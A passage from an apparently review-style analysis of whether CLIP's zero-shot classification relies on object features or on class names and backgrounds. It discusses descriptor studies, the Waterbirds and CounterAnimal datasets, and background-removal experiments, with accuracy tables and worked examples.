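Xue, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees*, measured the preference for names directly in the image-text scores. Across three datasets and three models, accuracy averaged 78.24% for prompts with only the class label and 24.31% for prompts with only descriptors. They then changed one part of a combined prompt at a time. On six datasets, replacing the label with a wrong one lowered the affinity by 0.059 on average, and replacing the descriptor with another class's lowered it by 0.002. For flowers, the wrong descriptors scored slightly higher than the right ones. Some of the "wrong" descriptors must have been true of the photograph anyway, since many flowers have yellow petals. The 0.002 figure therefore understates CLIP's sensitivity to false detail,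 though such cases would have to be very common to explain the 25-fold difference.

Sensible and nonsensical descriptors can also differ when their accuracy is equal. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed the class names from several sets of descriptors and represented each image by its similarity to every entry in a set. They then counted how many of each image's nearest neighbours in this representation were also its neighbours according to DINOv2, a model trained on images alone. Random descriptors had far less overlap than GPT-3's, despite similar accuracy when the class names were present. Class names had the most overlap. This suggests that a set of sensible descriptors captures some of what makes pictures alike. It does not show whether the likeness lies in the objects, because DINOv2 also receives the background.

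### Choosing attributes from images

Gare and colleagues think GPT-3's descriptors do badly without the class name because GPT-3 wrote them from that name alone, without seeing a picture. GPT-3 describes strawberries as red and ripe, which most are, but every strawberry in ImageNet-Sketch is a colourless line drawing. The word "red" therefore lowers the correct class's score relative to classes whose descriptions mention no colour. Redness is a property of the fruit, not its surroundings, so a description made up entirely of core features, in the ordinary sense, can still mislead when the kind of picture changes.

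Their remedy is to use images to select the attributes. They start with a large pool of attributes, remove any that contain a class name, and compute the affinity of each with a set of labelled ImageNet photographs. A linear classifier trained on these affinities gives every attribute a weight for every class. They keep the highest-weighted attributes for each class and assign a new image to the class whose attributes have the highest average affinity with it.

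| Attributes, without class names | Selection | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 descriptors | as GPT-3 assigned them | 15.50 |
| Same pool | top 5 per class | 19.40 |
| Larger pool | top 5 per class | 23.80 |
| GPT-3 pool | full weighted list, 16 images per class | 18.06 |
| Larger pool | full weighted list, 16 images per class | 45.53 |

Gare and colleagues use the second row to argue that the collapse cannot be entirely due to CLIP being unable to judge attributes without a class name, or to GPT-3's pool containing too few useful phrases. The same model did better with phrases from the same pool, so part of the problem is which phrases GPT-3 assigned to which class.

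Their own figures contradict their further claim that selection matters and vocabulary does not. Selecting better from GPT-3's pool gained 3.9 points, while changing the pool gained another 4.4 points with five attributes per class and 27 with full lists. The comparison with GPT-3 is also uneven, because the selection used labelled photographs and GPT-3 had none.

The 45.5% needs careful reading because the method has by then fitted a long list of words for each class to 16,000 labelled images, and such a fit can succeed even if the words mean little. As a useful control, Gare and colleagues described each image by its affinities with 1,024 texts and trained a linear classifier on these affinities, using all of ImageNet. The classifier reached 71.05% with real attributes and 65.37% with random strings, compared with 73.10% for CLIP's own image embedding, which has 1,024 numbers. Affinities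 with random strings preserve much of the information in the embedding, and the classifier learns from the labels how to use it. The real attributes' lead of 5.7 points is evidence that meaning helps, but the control did not cover the setting that produced the 45.5%, so that figure alone is not evidence of this.

The strawberry example also remains partly untested. The attributes in these comparisons were chosen using ImageNet photographs even when the test images were drawings, and the top five from GPT-3's pool raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch only from 9.60% to 10.57%. Choosing attributes using the drawings might help more. In a separate experiment, Gare and colleagues compared unlabelled drawings with ordinary photographs and found that affinity increased most for words such as "colorless" and "cartoon". Adding the top five words to prompts containing the class name raised accuracy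 on the drawings from 33.3% with "A photo of a {class}" to 35.3%.

Ma and colleagues also used labelled images to select descriptions, and got 50.10% accuracy on ImageNet with the class name's weight set to zero. However, the class names had already narrowed the choice to three candidates per image, so this result does not rule out the confound. The names' top candidate was right 61.87% of the time, so picking one of the three at random would be right in at least a fifth of cases. The selected descriptions did much better than random picking, but worse than always keeping the top candidate.

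### Descriptions with a high affinity

Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024), in *If CLIP Could Talk*, searched for texts that work well and then examined their content, whereas the experiments so far tested texts chosen in advance. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model, Mistral-7B, which wrote answers to 25 questions for each class. The reward was the average affinity between a description and photographs of the class, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model's original way of writing. They did this for seven vision-language models on six datasets, and in 33 of the 42 combinations the resulting descriptions classified images better than 80 standard prompts.

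ChatGPT then sorted the descriptions. Many, such as "Click to enlarge photo of" followed by the class name, contained no information about the class. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues call these texts spurious, a different use of the word from "spurious features" in an image. In 26 of the 33 successful cases, spurious texts either accounted for almost all of the improvement or produced a considerable improvement on their own. Informative descriptions helped on their own in 19 cases, and in 15 of these much of the gain came from non-visual information, such as where a species lives. ChatGPT's sorting matched the researchers' judgement 86% to 88% of the time, so these counts are approximate.

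For CLIP on a dataset of flowers, 45% of the descriptions were uninformative, and 64% of the rest were non-visual. Accuracy was 63.3% with the standard prompts, 66.9% with the visual descriptions and 73.5% with the non-visual ones. The non-visual descriptions improved accuracy more than averaging over random words did on the same dataset in Roth and colleagues' experiments, where accuracy rose from 62.9% to 66.3%.

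One possible reason is that many of the non-visual descriptions work as additional names. One description of the lenten rose gives its genus, *Helleborus*, and calls it a perennial plant native to Europe. Captions on gardening sites often contain such words. A phrase about habitat could also match the surroundings in the photograph, but testing that would require removing those surroundings. These descriptions also generally keep the class name, so the confound applies to them too. The study is therefore better evidence about what can raise an affinity than about what CLIP can recognise from appearance.

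### Responding to an object without identifying it

The reward in that experiment, like the paired test on Hard ImageNet, does not depend on the texts of other classes. Accuracy does, because the correct class's text has to score higher than theirs. A description's similarity score can therefore be much higher when the object is present without distinguishing the object's class from a thousand others.

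In an invented example, a photograph shows a zebra on a plain, and someone then paints the zebra out. The description of a zebra is "striped coat" and "four slender legs", and that of a horse is "four slender legs" and "long flowing mane".

| Text | Affinity with the zebra | Affinity without it |
|---|---|---|
| "striped coat" | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| "four slender legs" | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| "long flowing mane" | 0.25 | 0.14 |
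| Zebra description (average of the first two) | 0.230 | 0.115 |
| Horse description (average of the last two) | 0.235 | 0.125 |

The zebra description loses half its affinity when the zebra is removed, about as much as the average description lost on Hard ImageNet. By the paired test, its score depends on the object. The photograph is still misclassified, because the horse description scores 0.005 higher. Removing the zebra also cuts the horse description's affinity by nearly half, although the picture never contained a horse.

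A simple model shows why the two measurements can come apart. Suppose that the affinity of an animal description $t$ with an image $x$ is

$$A(x,t)=b_t+p(x)+f_t(x)$$

where $b_t$ is the text's baseline affinity, $p(x)$ is what the presence of any animal adds to any description of an animal, and $f_t(x)$ is what the particular features named in $t$ add. Painting out the animal lowers the affinity by $p(x)+f_t(x)$. The difference between two descriptions $t$ and $s$ is

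$$A(x,t)-A(x,s)=(b_t-b_s)+(f_t(x)-f_s(x))$$

and $p(x)$ has dropped out. A large $p(x)$ makes the description look very responsive in the paired test and does nothing to separate a zebra from a horse. The baselines have the opposite effect. They contribute nothing to the fall, but a text with a high baseline can win the comparison without a good match. Li and colleagues ran into this when the raw affinities of their descriptions gave poor training labels until they rescaled each class.

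The number of classes also matters. If the correct description outscored each incorrect description 99.8% of the time, independently of the others, it would rank first among 15 classes 97% of the time, but among 1,000 classes only 14% of the time. In practice the comparisons are not independent, since a description that fails to distinguish a zebra from a horse may well fail to distinguish it from a donkey too, but the calculation shows how fast small chances of confusion add up. Ma and colleagues give feathers as an example of a shared feature, which appears in descriptions of both parrots and sparrows.

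So 15.5% accuracy is compatible with a fall of more than half in affinity, even if the text were the same. In fact, Li and colleagues used one GPT-4 sentence per class, and Gare and colleagues used short GPT-3 phrases. Better-written descriptions might well exceed 15.5%, but the large fall in affinity on removal does not show by how much.

### Evidence for a particular feature

Removing the zebra takes away its stripes, legs and everything else, so a fall in the score for "striped coat" could come from losing any of them. Testing one feature requires a smaller edit, such as repainting the coat plain brown without changing the animal's shape. If the score for "striped coat" depends on the stripes, it should fall sharply, while the score for "four slender legs" should hardly change. Hiding the legs in tall grass should have the opposite effect. Both edits are needed because, with only one,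 a fall in the score might be a general effect of editing the picture.

Gare and colleagues came close to this for colour by searching the web for pictures of fruit and vegetables in unusual colours, such as yellow aubergines and purple lemons. With class names, CLIP's accuracy was 81.0% on ordinary pictures and 51.3% on these, and it tended to mistake a yellow aubergine for something that is usually yellow, such as a lemon. The new pictures also included drawings, so colour may not explain the whole difference. The same pictures could be used to test descriptions, by checking whether "yellow" scores higher for a yellow aubergine than for an ordinary one while the score for "smooth, glossy skin" stays the same.

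The text can also be varied while the photograph stays the same. Without the class name, "striped coat" should score well above "spotted coat" on a zebra and below it on a leopard. Buettner and Kovashka, and Xue and colleagues, swapped adjectives and descriptors in a similar way, but they kept the name, which may have masked a response to the other words. Scoring the descriptions of other classes on the same edited photographs would show how much of any change in score is not specific to the correct description.

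Pham and colleagues' own classifier provides an example of strong evidence that descriptions affect predictions. It locates 12 parts of a bird, scores each against a separate description, and adds up the scores, without using the species name. Swapping the descriptions between species reduced its accuracy on CUB-200 from 64.33% to 0.88%, so its predictions clearly depend on what the descriptions say. In one case, it mistook an eastern bluebird for an indigo bunting. The researchers made a new class by copying the bunting's descriptions and rewriting those for the throat and wings to suit the bluebird, which corrected the prediction. With the new wing description, the score for the wing region rose from 0.57 to 0.74. This classifier had extra training on nearly 300,000 bird photographs with part descriptions, so its results do not carry over to ordinary CLIP.

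For CLIP itself, heat maps can show which image regions contribute to the similarity with a given text. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) compute such maps in *Grad-ECLIP* from the gradient of the similarity, and check them by deleting and inserting pixels in order of importance and tracking the score. For "striped coat", the map should highlight the zebra's flank, and deleting the flank should lower the similarity with that text more than with "four slender legs". Gare and colleagues made simpler maps for a hippopotamus and a crocodile, using each animal's selected attributes without its class name. These maps located the animals, which is evidence that the model responds to them, but each map combined all of an animal's attributes, so it cannot separate the effect of one from another.

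## Removing the background from Waterbirds

Waterbirds is a set of composite pictures of birds in front of land or water, whether or not they live there. The paired test on Hard ImageNet measured how much an edit changed one text's affinity. Waterbirds has two classes, so this test can also show whether removing the background changes the model's answer.

### Four groups of birds

Shiori Sagawa and colleagues made the dataset for a 2020 paper on training classifiers. They took bird photographs from CUB-200-2011, which come with masks, sorted the species into landbirds and waterbirds, and pasted each bird onto a scene from a dataset called Places. If $F$ is the bird photograph, $B$ the scene and $A$ a mask that equals 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere, the picture is

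$$x=A\odot F+(1-A)\odot B$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. This construction makes clean edits possible. The procedure in *Inference Dynamics* (2026), for example, replaces $B$ with a scene of the opposite type and leaves every pixel of the bird as it was.

In the training set, 95% of the birds have a matching background, so a classifier can score 95% there just by detecting water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. In the test set, half of each class appears on each background. Zero-shot CLIP does not use the training set, so any preference it has for matching backgrounds comes from the captions it was trained on. The table gives the accuracy Peng and colleagues measured for unmodified CLIP ViT-B/32 on each group.

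| Group | Test pictures | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 2,255 | 88.47 |
| Landbird on water | 2,255 | 34.55 |
| Waterbird on land | 642 | 59.03 |
| Waterbird on water | 642 | 94.39 |

The average accuracy over all the test pictures is 64.88%, which doesn't show that the classifier does well on matching backgrounds and gets nearly two thirds of the landbirds on water wrong. The average also depends heavily on the share of pictures in each group. With the training set's shares, the same four group accuracies would average 87.4%, and *PerceptionCLIP* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports 87.34% for the same encoder on the training set. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four, does not depend on the size of the groups.

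The accuracy of the lowest-scoring group varies between studies. For ViT-B/32, *SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 27.5%, while An and colleagues report 47.28%. The studies used different images, and the wording of the prompts also affects the result. Comparing accuracy before and after removing the background is therefore reliable only within one study. Even then, a different group may score lowest after the edit.

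### Accuracy without the background

Dai and Joshi (2024), in *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, erased the backgrounds using the dataset's masks. They compared each picture with "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird". On the original pictures, accuracy on the worst group was 35.67% for a CLIP vision transformer (ViT) and 36.14% for a CLIP ResNet. Without backgrounds, accuracy rose on both mismatched groups, hardly changed for landbirds on land, and fell for waterbirds on water in all three encoders they tested. They show the sizes of these changes only in a chart and do not say what replaced the backgrounds.

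*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports figures for a similar test, but for a classifier trained on Waterbirds rather than zero-shot CLIP. Replacing the background with the image's mean colour raised accuracy from 70.5% to 78.1% for landbirds on water and from 77.0% to 84.1% for waterbirds on land. Accuracy fell by 8.9 points for both landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. The average only fell from 84.7% to 84.1%, even though accuracy in every group changed by 7 to 9 points.

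Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report the largest gain, in *Spurious Feature Eraser*. They used prompts of the same form and masked the background with Segment Anything, a general model for outlining objects. They do not state the fill colour either. Besides Waterbirds, they tested two sets of pictures they had made with image generators, choosing settings likely to mislead, such as spiders on a beach or deer in a desert. BLIP-2, listed in the table, is another vision-language model.

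| Pictures | Model | Worst group, original → masked (%) | Average, original → masked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiders and crabs | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 42.00 → 90.40 | 66.00 → 91.40 |
| Camels and deer | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 66.40 → 87.20 | 83.20 → 93.60 |
| Waterbirds | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 40.04 → 51.53 | 67.67 → 71.97 |
| Waterbirds | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 32.87 → 40.81 | 83.71 → 85.48 |
| Waterbirds | BLIP-2 | 28.19 → 35.05 | 57.65 → 54.38 |

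In their introduction, Ma and colleagues report a 48% gain for the worst group. This figure is in percentage points and refers to the spiders and crabs, where the result rose from 42.0% to 90.4%. That is a gain of 48.4 points, or a relative gain of 115%. On Waterbirds, the same encoder gained 11.5 points.

Imperfect masks probably explain part of the difference. In the Waterbirds test set, each landbird group has 2,255 images and each waterbird group has 642. An accuracy of 51.53% corresponds to 1,162 correct landbirds but to no whole number of waterbirds, so the worst group after masking was still a landbird group. For the average to reach 71.97%, the other landbird group must have scored at least 76%, even if every waterbird was classified correctly. The two landbird groups contain the same kinds of bird, so they should have scored about the same if masking had completely removed the backgrounds.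 The gap of about 25 points means that the masked images still differed according to their original background. Segment Anything may have left some water around the birds or found the birds less reliably on water. In either case, 11.5 points probably underestimates the effect of complete background removal for this encoder.

### Is the bird in the embedding?

Ma and colleagues infer that CLIP has already learned features of the object, but that the background leads it to the wrong class. In one of their examples, a deer in a desert, CLIP classified the whole picture as a camel with a probability of 0.81 and the desert alone as a camel with 0.99, but it classified the deer alone as a deer with 0.97.

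For Waterbirds, the inference makes two separate claims: that the image embedding contains enough information about the bird, and that the background is what keeps CLIP from using it. Dai and Joshi provide a test of both because they applied two kinds of classifier to the same embeddings. One was the usual pair of class texts. The other was a linear probe, a single layer that learns from labelled pictures how to weight the numbers in the embedding. They also tried removing the background from the embedding instead of from the picture. If $v$ is the embedding of the picture and $b$ the embedding of its bare scene, they computed

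$$v'=v-\frac{\langle v,b\rangle}{\langle b,b\rangle}\,b$$

which leaves nothing in the direction of $b$. The worst-group accuracies were as follows.

| Classifier | Background | ViT (%) | ResNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class texts | present | 35.67 | 36.14 |
| Class texts | projected out of the embedding | 55.45 | 75.23 |
| Linear probe | present | 72.27 | 61.37 |
| Linear probe | projected out of the embedding | 88.16 | 79.28 |
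| Linear probe | erased from the picture | 91.12 | 87.23 |

The first claim is well supported. A probe can find the bird even with the background in place, and a probe trained with extra weight on the rarer groups reaches 85.67% with the ViT. So the information is available, though only after training on labels for this task.

The second claim is incomplete. After the background is projected out, the ViT's embeddings give 55.45% with the class texts and 88.16% with the probe, a difference of 33 points due to the choice of classifier. With the ResNet, that difference is only 4 points, so the class texts are a much bigger problem for the ViT.

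One problem is that the class texts also describe surroundings. Dai and Joshi found that "a photo of a camel" matches deserts without camels better than pastures, and the word "waterbird" itself contains "water". When they projected out the text embedding for land or water instead of the embedding of the scene, the ViT's worst-group accuracy fell to 17.45%, perhaps because this also removed some of the information needed to match images to the class texts.

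Another possible fault is an imbalance between the two texts. Let the waterbird lead be the affinity with the waterbird text minus the affinity with the landbird text, and suppose that

$$L=c+o+s$$

where $c$ is a constant difference between the texts, $o$ comes from the bird and $s$ from the scene. CLIP answers "waterbird" when $L$ is positive. In an invented example, $c$ is −0.004, $o$ is ±0.003 and $s$ is ±0.012.

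| Picture | Lead with the scene | Lead without it |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | −0.019 (right) | −0.007 (right) |
| Landbird on water | +0.005 (wrong) | −0.007 (right) |
| Waterbird on land | −0.013 (wrong) | −0.001 (wrong) |
| Waterbird on water | +0.011 (right) | −0.001 (wrong) |

Erasing the scene corrects the classification of the landbird on water, brings the waterbird on land closer to the right answer, and causes the waterbird on water to be misclassified. Real birds vary around these values, so some waterbirds on land would cross zero, raising accuracy on that group. This is close to the pattern Dai and Joshi observed. The bird's contribution has the right sign in all four pictures, and moving the threshold from zero to −0.004 would classify every erased picture correctly. A probe can learn that threshold, but classifying with the class texts fixes it at zero.

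Ma and colleagues' method fits this account. For each test picture, it adjusts the numbers that represent the wording part of the prompts until the background alone no longer favours either class. In the sum above, this pushes $c+s$ towards zero and leaves $o$, whereas masking removes only $s$. With the same masks, the method raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 65.25% for ViT-B/32 and 58.88% for ViT-L/14, compared with 51.53% and 40.81% for masking. For BLIP-2 it did no better than masking.

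### Naming the background in the prompt

An and colleagues kept the picture the same and added its background to the prompts for both classes, as in "a photo of a waterbird, on land". They used Grad-CAM, which computes a heat map from the gradient of the correct class's probability, to estimate which parts of the picture CLIP relied on. They averaged the heat over the bird and over the rest of the picture, then scaled the two averages to add up to 100%.

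| Background named in the prompt | Saliency on the bird (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 62.8 |
| Wrong one | 62.6 |
| Random characters | 62.3 |
| Correct one | 66.3 |

The controls rule out the explanation that any longer prompt would have the same effect. But these percentages compare averages per pixel, so they overstate the bird's share of the total heat. For a bird that fills a fifth of the picture, 62.8% corresponds to only about 30% of the total.

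This saliency result is weaker evidence than removing the background. A gradient measures how CLIP's output responds to small changes in the existing image. It does not show what CLIP would predict without the background, and saliency could rise by 3.5 points without changing any prediction. The paper gives no measure of spread for this rise.

An and colleagues' accuracy results are mixed. They ran these tests on the training set, and CLIP had to infer for itself whether the background was land or water. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.28% to 66.07% for ViT-B/32, the encoder they used for the saliency averages, and barely changed for ViT-L/14. For ViT-B/16 it fell from 26.79% to 16.07%, a difference of six pictures, from 15 to 9 of the 56 waterbirds on land.

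There is also a reason to expect only a small effect. Suppose the text embedding were just the sum of a part for the class, $n$, and a part for the background phrase, $e$. The difference between the two classes' affinities would then be

$$\langle f(x),\,n_w+e\rangle-\langle f(x),\,n_l+e\rangle=\langle f(x),\,n_w-n_l\rangle$$

and the phrase would cancel. CLIP's text encoder comes fairly close to this. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, embedded 5,000 pairs of words such as "bird" and "swamp", separately and together. For ViT-B/16, the joint embedding had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with the sum of the separate ones. Naming the background can change the answer only through the part that does not add up, including the rescaling of each text embedding to length one.

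### Training the encoder to ignore backgrounds

Image embeddings are roughly additive as well. Zaazou and Thomas pasted objects onto random scenes 300,000 times and compared each composite's embedding with the sum of the object's and the scene's embeddings. The average similarity was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, but 0.66 for DINOv2. Zaazou and Thomas used this additivity to train an encoder whose embedding of a bird stays the same when the background changes.

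The method has two stages. For each of about 5,000 birds from CUB, they paste the bird onto $K=10$ random scenes, embed the results with the original encoder, and average them:

$$a\approx v_{\text{bird}}+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_{\text{scene}}^{(k)}$$

Averaging tends to cancel the features specific to each scene, leaving the bird plus an offset that is about the same for every bird. This average, rescaled to length one, is the bird's anchor $a$. The second stage pastes the bird onto new scenes and trains the encoder to reduce $1-\cos(f(x),a)$, so that the same bird maps to the same point in any scene.

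The table shows the worst-group accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds before and after this training.

| Classifier | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Class texts | 51.3 | 72.1 |
| Linear probe, 95% of its training birds on matching backgrounds | 61.6 | 92.1 |
| Linear probe, all of its training birds on matching backgrounds | 24.5 | 91.8 |

Seeing many birds on random backgrounds explains only some of the gain. When Zaazou and Thomas trained an encoder on the same composites with ordinary class labels, the probes reached 82.7% and 71.4%. The test is favourable, however, because Waterbirds, like the composites, consists of CUB birds on Places scenes, although they kept its test birds out of the training. An encoder that largely ignores backgrounds still has a 20-point gap between the class texts and the probe, which is further evidence that the background is not the only obstacle.

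This training also makes the encoder worse at recognising scenes. Zaazou and Thomas tested both versions on photographs of 24 kinds of scene and object, and mean accuracy fell from 89% to 27%. It fell from 81% to 1% on oceans, from 93% to 0% on classrooms and from 92% to 1% on canyons. Accuracy stayed higher on igloos (81%) and windmills (70%), which are more like objects. The encoder had been trained to ignore these 24 types, so the loss may be smaller for others.

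Erasing the background from a picture doesn't have this drawback, because the original still exists. The same model can classify the bird from the erased version and the place from the original. Training the context out of the encoder removes it for every later use, including those where the object is hard to see. Zaazou and Thomas accept this tradeoff and recommend the method for wildlife cameras, among other uses. Li and colleagues' results are a reason for caution even there, since adding a classifier that relied more on context improved recognition at new camera locations.

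### Pasted birds and coarse classes

A high score on Waterbirds does not guarantee that a model recognises birds elsewhere. Zaazou and Thomas repeated their training with two random vectors as targets, one for all landbirds and one for all waterbirds. A probe on the resulting encoder scored 90.2% on the worst group in Waterbirds, but a probe for telling bramblings from bulbuls in natural photographs scored only 11.7%.

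Pasted birds also lack the right shadows, lighting and scale. All four groups consist of composites, so this cannot easily explain the differences between them, but it may lower accuracy in every group. Half the test birds have the wrong background by design, so the dataset cannot be used to estimate how often such pictures occur in practice.

The two classes are unusual because they are defined by habitat. CLIP might recognise an albatross but fail to match it with "waterbird", and this would count as an error about the bird. Scoring the 200 species names and then sorting the winning species into land and water would separate failures to recognise the bird from failures to link its species to the class name. Having only two classes also makes a misleading background more harmful. Water raises the image's similarity to "waterbird", which is the only alternative to "landbird". With a thousand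 classes, the same water would have to favour one wrong class enough to overtake the right one.

All these removal tests used class names, so they do not show whether concept descriptions would be robust to the background here, as they were on Hard ImageNet. A test of concept descriptions would work better with individual species, because waterbirds such as albatrosses, puffins and mallards look too different for one description to fit them all.

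## CounterAnimal and the dispute over what its accuracy gap means

CounterAnimal is a set of wildlife photographs sorted by background. The animals were photographed in their scenes rather than pasted onto them, and the model chooses among all 1,000 ImageNet class names, so the dataset avoids two weaknesses of Waterbirds. But in real photographs, the background may be related to the animal's pose, size or coloring, which is not the case in the Waterbirds test set. CLIP is much less accurate on CounterAnimal's unusual backgrounds than on its common ones, and researchers disagree about how much of this gap the backgrounds cause.

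### Polar bears on snow and on grass

CLIP had far outperformed classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels in earlier robustness tests. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) suspected that those tests overstated CLIP's robustness, because researchers had designed them around the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained classifiers. They wanted to test the associations that CLIP itself learns from captioned web pictures.

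To build CounterAnimal, researchers searched iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations, for animals that are also ImageNet classes, and collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each. They manually removed photographs that were damaged, showed the wrong animal or more than one kind, or had an animal that was largely hidden or didn't fill most of the frame. They then labelled each background with one of 14 words, such as "snow", "grass", "tree" or "human".

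The last step used a CLIP model, ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, with the default prompt "A photo of" followed by the class name. (The letter in such names gives the model's size, and the number is the width in pixels of the square patches it divides a picture into.) Wang and colleagues kept the classes in which this model's accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. In each class, the photographs with the background that had the highest accuracy became the easy group, and those with the background that had the lowest became the hard group. This left 45 classes, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

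The model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow and 70.91% of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy was 87.76% in the sky and 41.84% in trees. The table gives averages over the 45 classes for this model and some others.

| Model | Training data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 67.13 | 36.95 | 30.18 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's | 69.13 | 45.62 | 23.51 |
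| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's | 73.08 | 56.56 | 16.52 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.18 | 53.18 | 20.00 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 85.38 | 70.28 | 15.10 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.23 | 66.27 | 15.96 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.29 | 79.90 | 9.39 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.57 | 76.96 | 10.61 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 84.97 | 74.98 | 9.99 |

Every CLIP model in the main comparison did worse on the hard group, though larger models had smaller drops. More training data made no clear difference by itself, since ViT-B/16 dropped more after training on LAION-2B's two billion pairs than on OpenAI's 400 million. Data quality seemed to matter more, as models trained on the carefully filtered DataComp-1B usually had smaller drops than models of the same size trained on LAION-2B. The ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 had about the same easy accuracy as OpenAI's ViT-L/14, but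 its drop was five points smaller, the reverse of the usual ranking.

A separate experiment suggests that CLIP's training objective protects against relying on backgrounds no better than training on ordinary labels does. Wang and colleagues made a dataset of nine classes in which 80% of each class's training pictures shared a background colour. They fine-tuned one version of CLIP with its own objective and another with ordinary labels, then tested both on pictures that broke the link between class and colour. CLIP's objective had no real advantage, even when the captions named the background colour.

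Better models' smaller drops in percentage points are weak evidence that they rely less on backgrounds, because a model that makes few errors of any kind has less room for a large drop. Among models trained on LAION-2B, ViT-B/16 made 1.75 times as many errors on the hard group as on the easy group, and the much larger ViT-bigG/14 made 1.85 times as many. By this ratio, the larger model was just as sensitive to whatever separates the groups. Wang and colleagues also compared each model's hard accuracy with the level expected from its easy accuracy. Their conclusions about size and data quality held on that measure, so the answer depends on the scale used.

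### Choosing the groups by accuracy

Wang and colleagues used accuracy to pick CounterAnimal's hard groups, so some of the drop in accuracy must be due to chance. An average class has about 160 easy and 130 hard photographs, and with groups of this size the difference in accuracy has a standard error of five to six points. A 5% threshold therefore excludes few chance differences, and choosing the best and worst of several backgrounds exaggerates the gap.

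The other three ViT-B/32 models in the comparison provide a check because they were not used to select the groups. Their accuracy dropped by 22 to 24 points, compared with 30 for the model that was. The main test used the same prompt for every model. When Wang and colleagues averaged over 80 prompts instead, the drop for the model used in the selection fell to 23.46 points, and they concluded that the selection had mainly overfitted the prompt. For a few classes, accuracy was higher on the hard background. For example, ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M recognised 85% of beavers on grass and 76% in water, their easy background.

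Luck, then, accounts for perhaps a quarter of the choosing model's drop and much less of the others'. A more serious problem remains after switching models. Suppose that the accuracy of model $m$ on group $g$ is

$$\mathrm{acc}_m(g)=q(g)+s_m(g)+e_m(g)$$

where $q$ reflects how recognisable the animals in the group are to any model, $s_m$ is the effect of the background on model $m$, and $e_m$ covers chance and the quirks of that model. Picking the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy favours large differences in all three terms. Testing a second model replaces $e_m$ but leaves $q$ alone. A drop that appears in every model is therefore not a quirk of one of them, but it could come from the backgrounds or from the animals.

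The animals themselves probably differ between the easy and hard groups. Flamingos in the easy group are in water, while those in the hard group are in the sky, presumably flying with their necks and legs stretched out. A vulture in a tree is likely to have its wings folded and some branches in front of it.

To address the worry about selection, Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels to choose the groups, and called the result CounterAnimal-I. The table shows the accuracy drops, in percentage points, on both versions.

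| Model | Groups chosen by CLIP | Groups chosen by an ImageNet model |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 23.51 | 19.84 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/32 | 15.48 | 22.85 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (OpenAI) | 16.52 | 17.10 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 9.99 | 18.42 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (LAION-2B) | 15.96 | 15.75 |
| ImageNet ViT-L/16 | 11.05 | 19.63 |

The ranking reverses, and ImageNet-trained models now have the larger accuracy drops. Wang and colleagues had expected this because they think models learn different associations from different training data, and the procedure reveals those of whichever model is used. That is reasonable, but it means that neither version can show which kind of model relies more on backgrounds in general.

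The CLIP results also cast doubt on whether most of the drop comes from associations peculiar to CLIP's training data. If it did, ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B should drop much more on the first version than on the second, whose groups were chosen using an ImageNet-trained model. It drops by about 16 points on both. Either models learn many of the same associations from both kinds of training data, or the two procedures selected many of the same difficult animals.

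The reply also examines how common the backgrounds are. Wang and colleagues looked up class names in a search tool for LAION-5B, a very large public set of web images, and counted the backgrounds among the 100 closest matches. The easy background was more common in 36 of the 44 classes they list and the hard background in seven, with one tie. Some counts are tiny (one flamingo in water and none in the sky), but the pattern is too lopsided to be chance. CLIP's accuracy does follow how common the backgrounds are on the web.

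However, the animal's appearance may be familiar as well as the place. Two of the seven exceptions are the Arctic fox, with 23 matches on snow and 26 on grass, and the ptarmigan, a grouse of cold regions, with 13 and 15. Grass is not a rare background for either, yet the choosing model's accuracy was lower on grass than on snow, by 41 points for the fox and 29 points for the ptarmigan. Both animals are white in winter and mostly brown or grey in summer, and one of ImageNet's names for the fox is "white fox". The photographs on grass probably show many animals in summer colours, which would be harder to match with the name whatever the background.

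Later researchers have often kept the original interpretation. *SwordBench* (2026), for example, describes the drop as evidence that CLIP bases its predictions partly on the background.

### Cluster-based Concept Importance

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, challenged this interpretation by looking at individual predictions. An error on an unusual background may have nothing to do with the background. In one example, CLIP called a jaguar a cheetah based on evidence from the animal itself. A correct answer on a familiar background may also depend on that background, as when CLIP recognised a water ouzel, a bird of fast streams, from the surrounding water.

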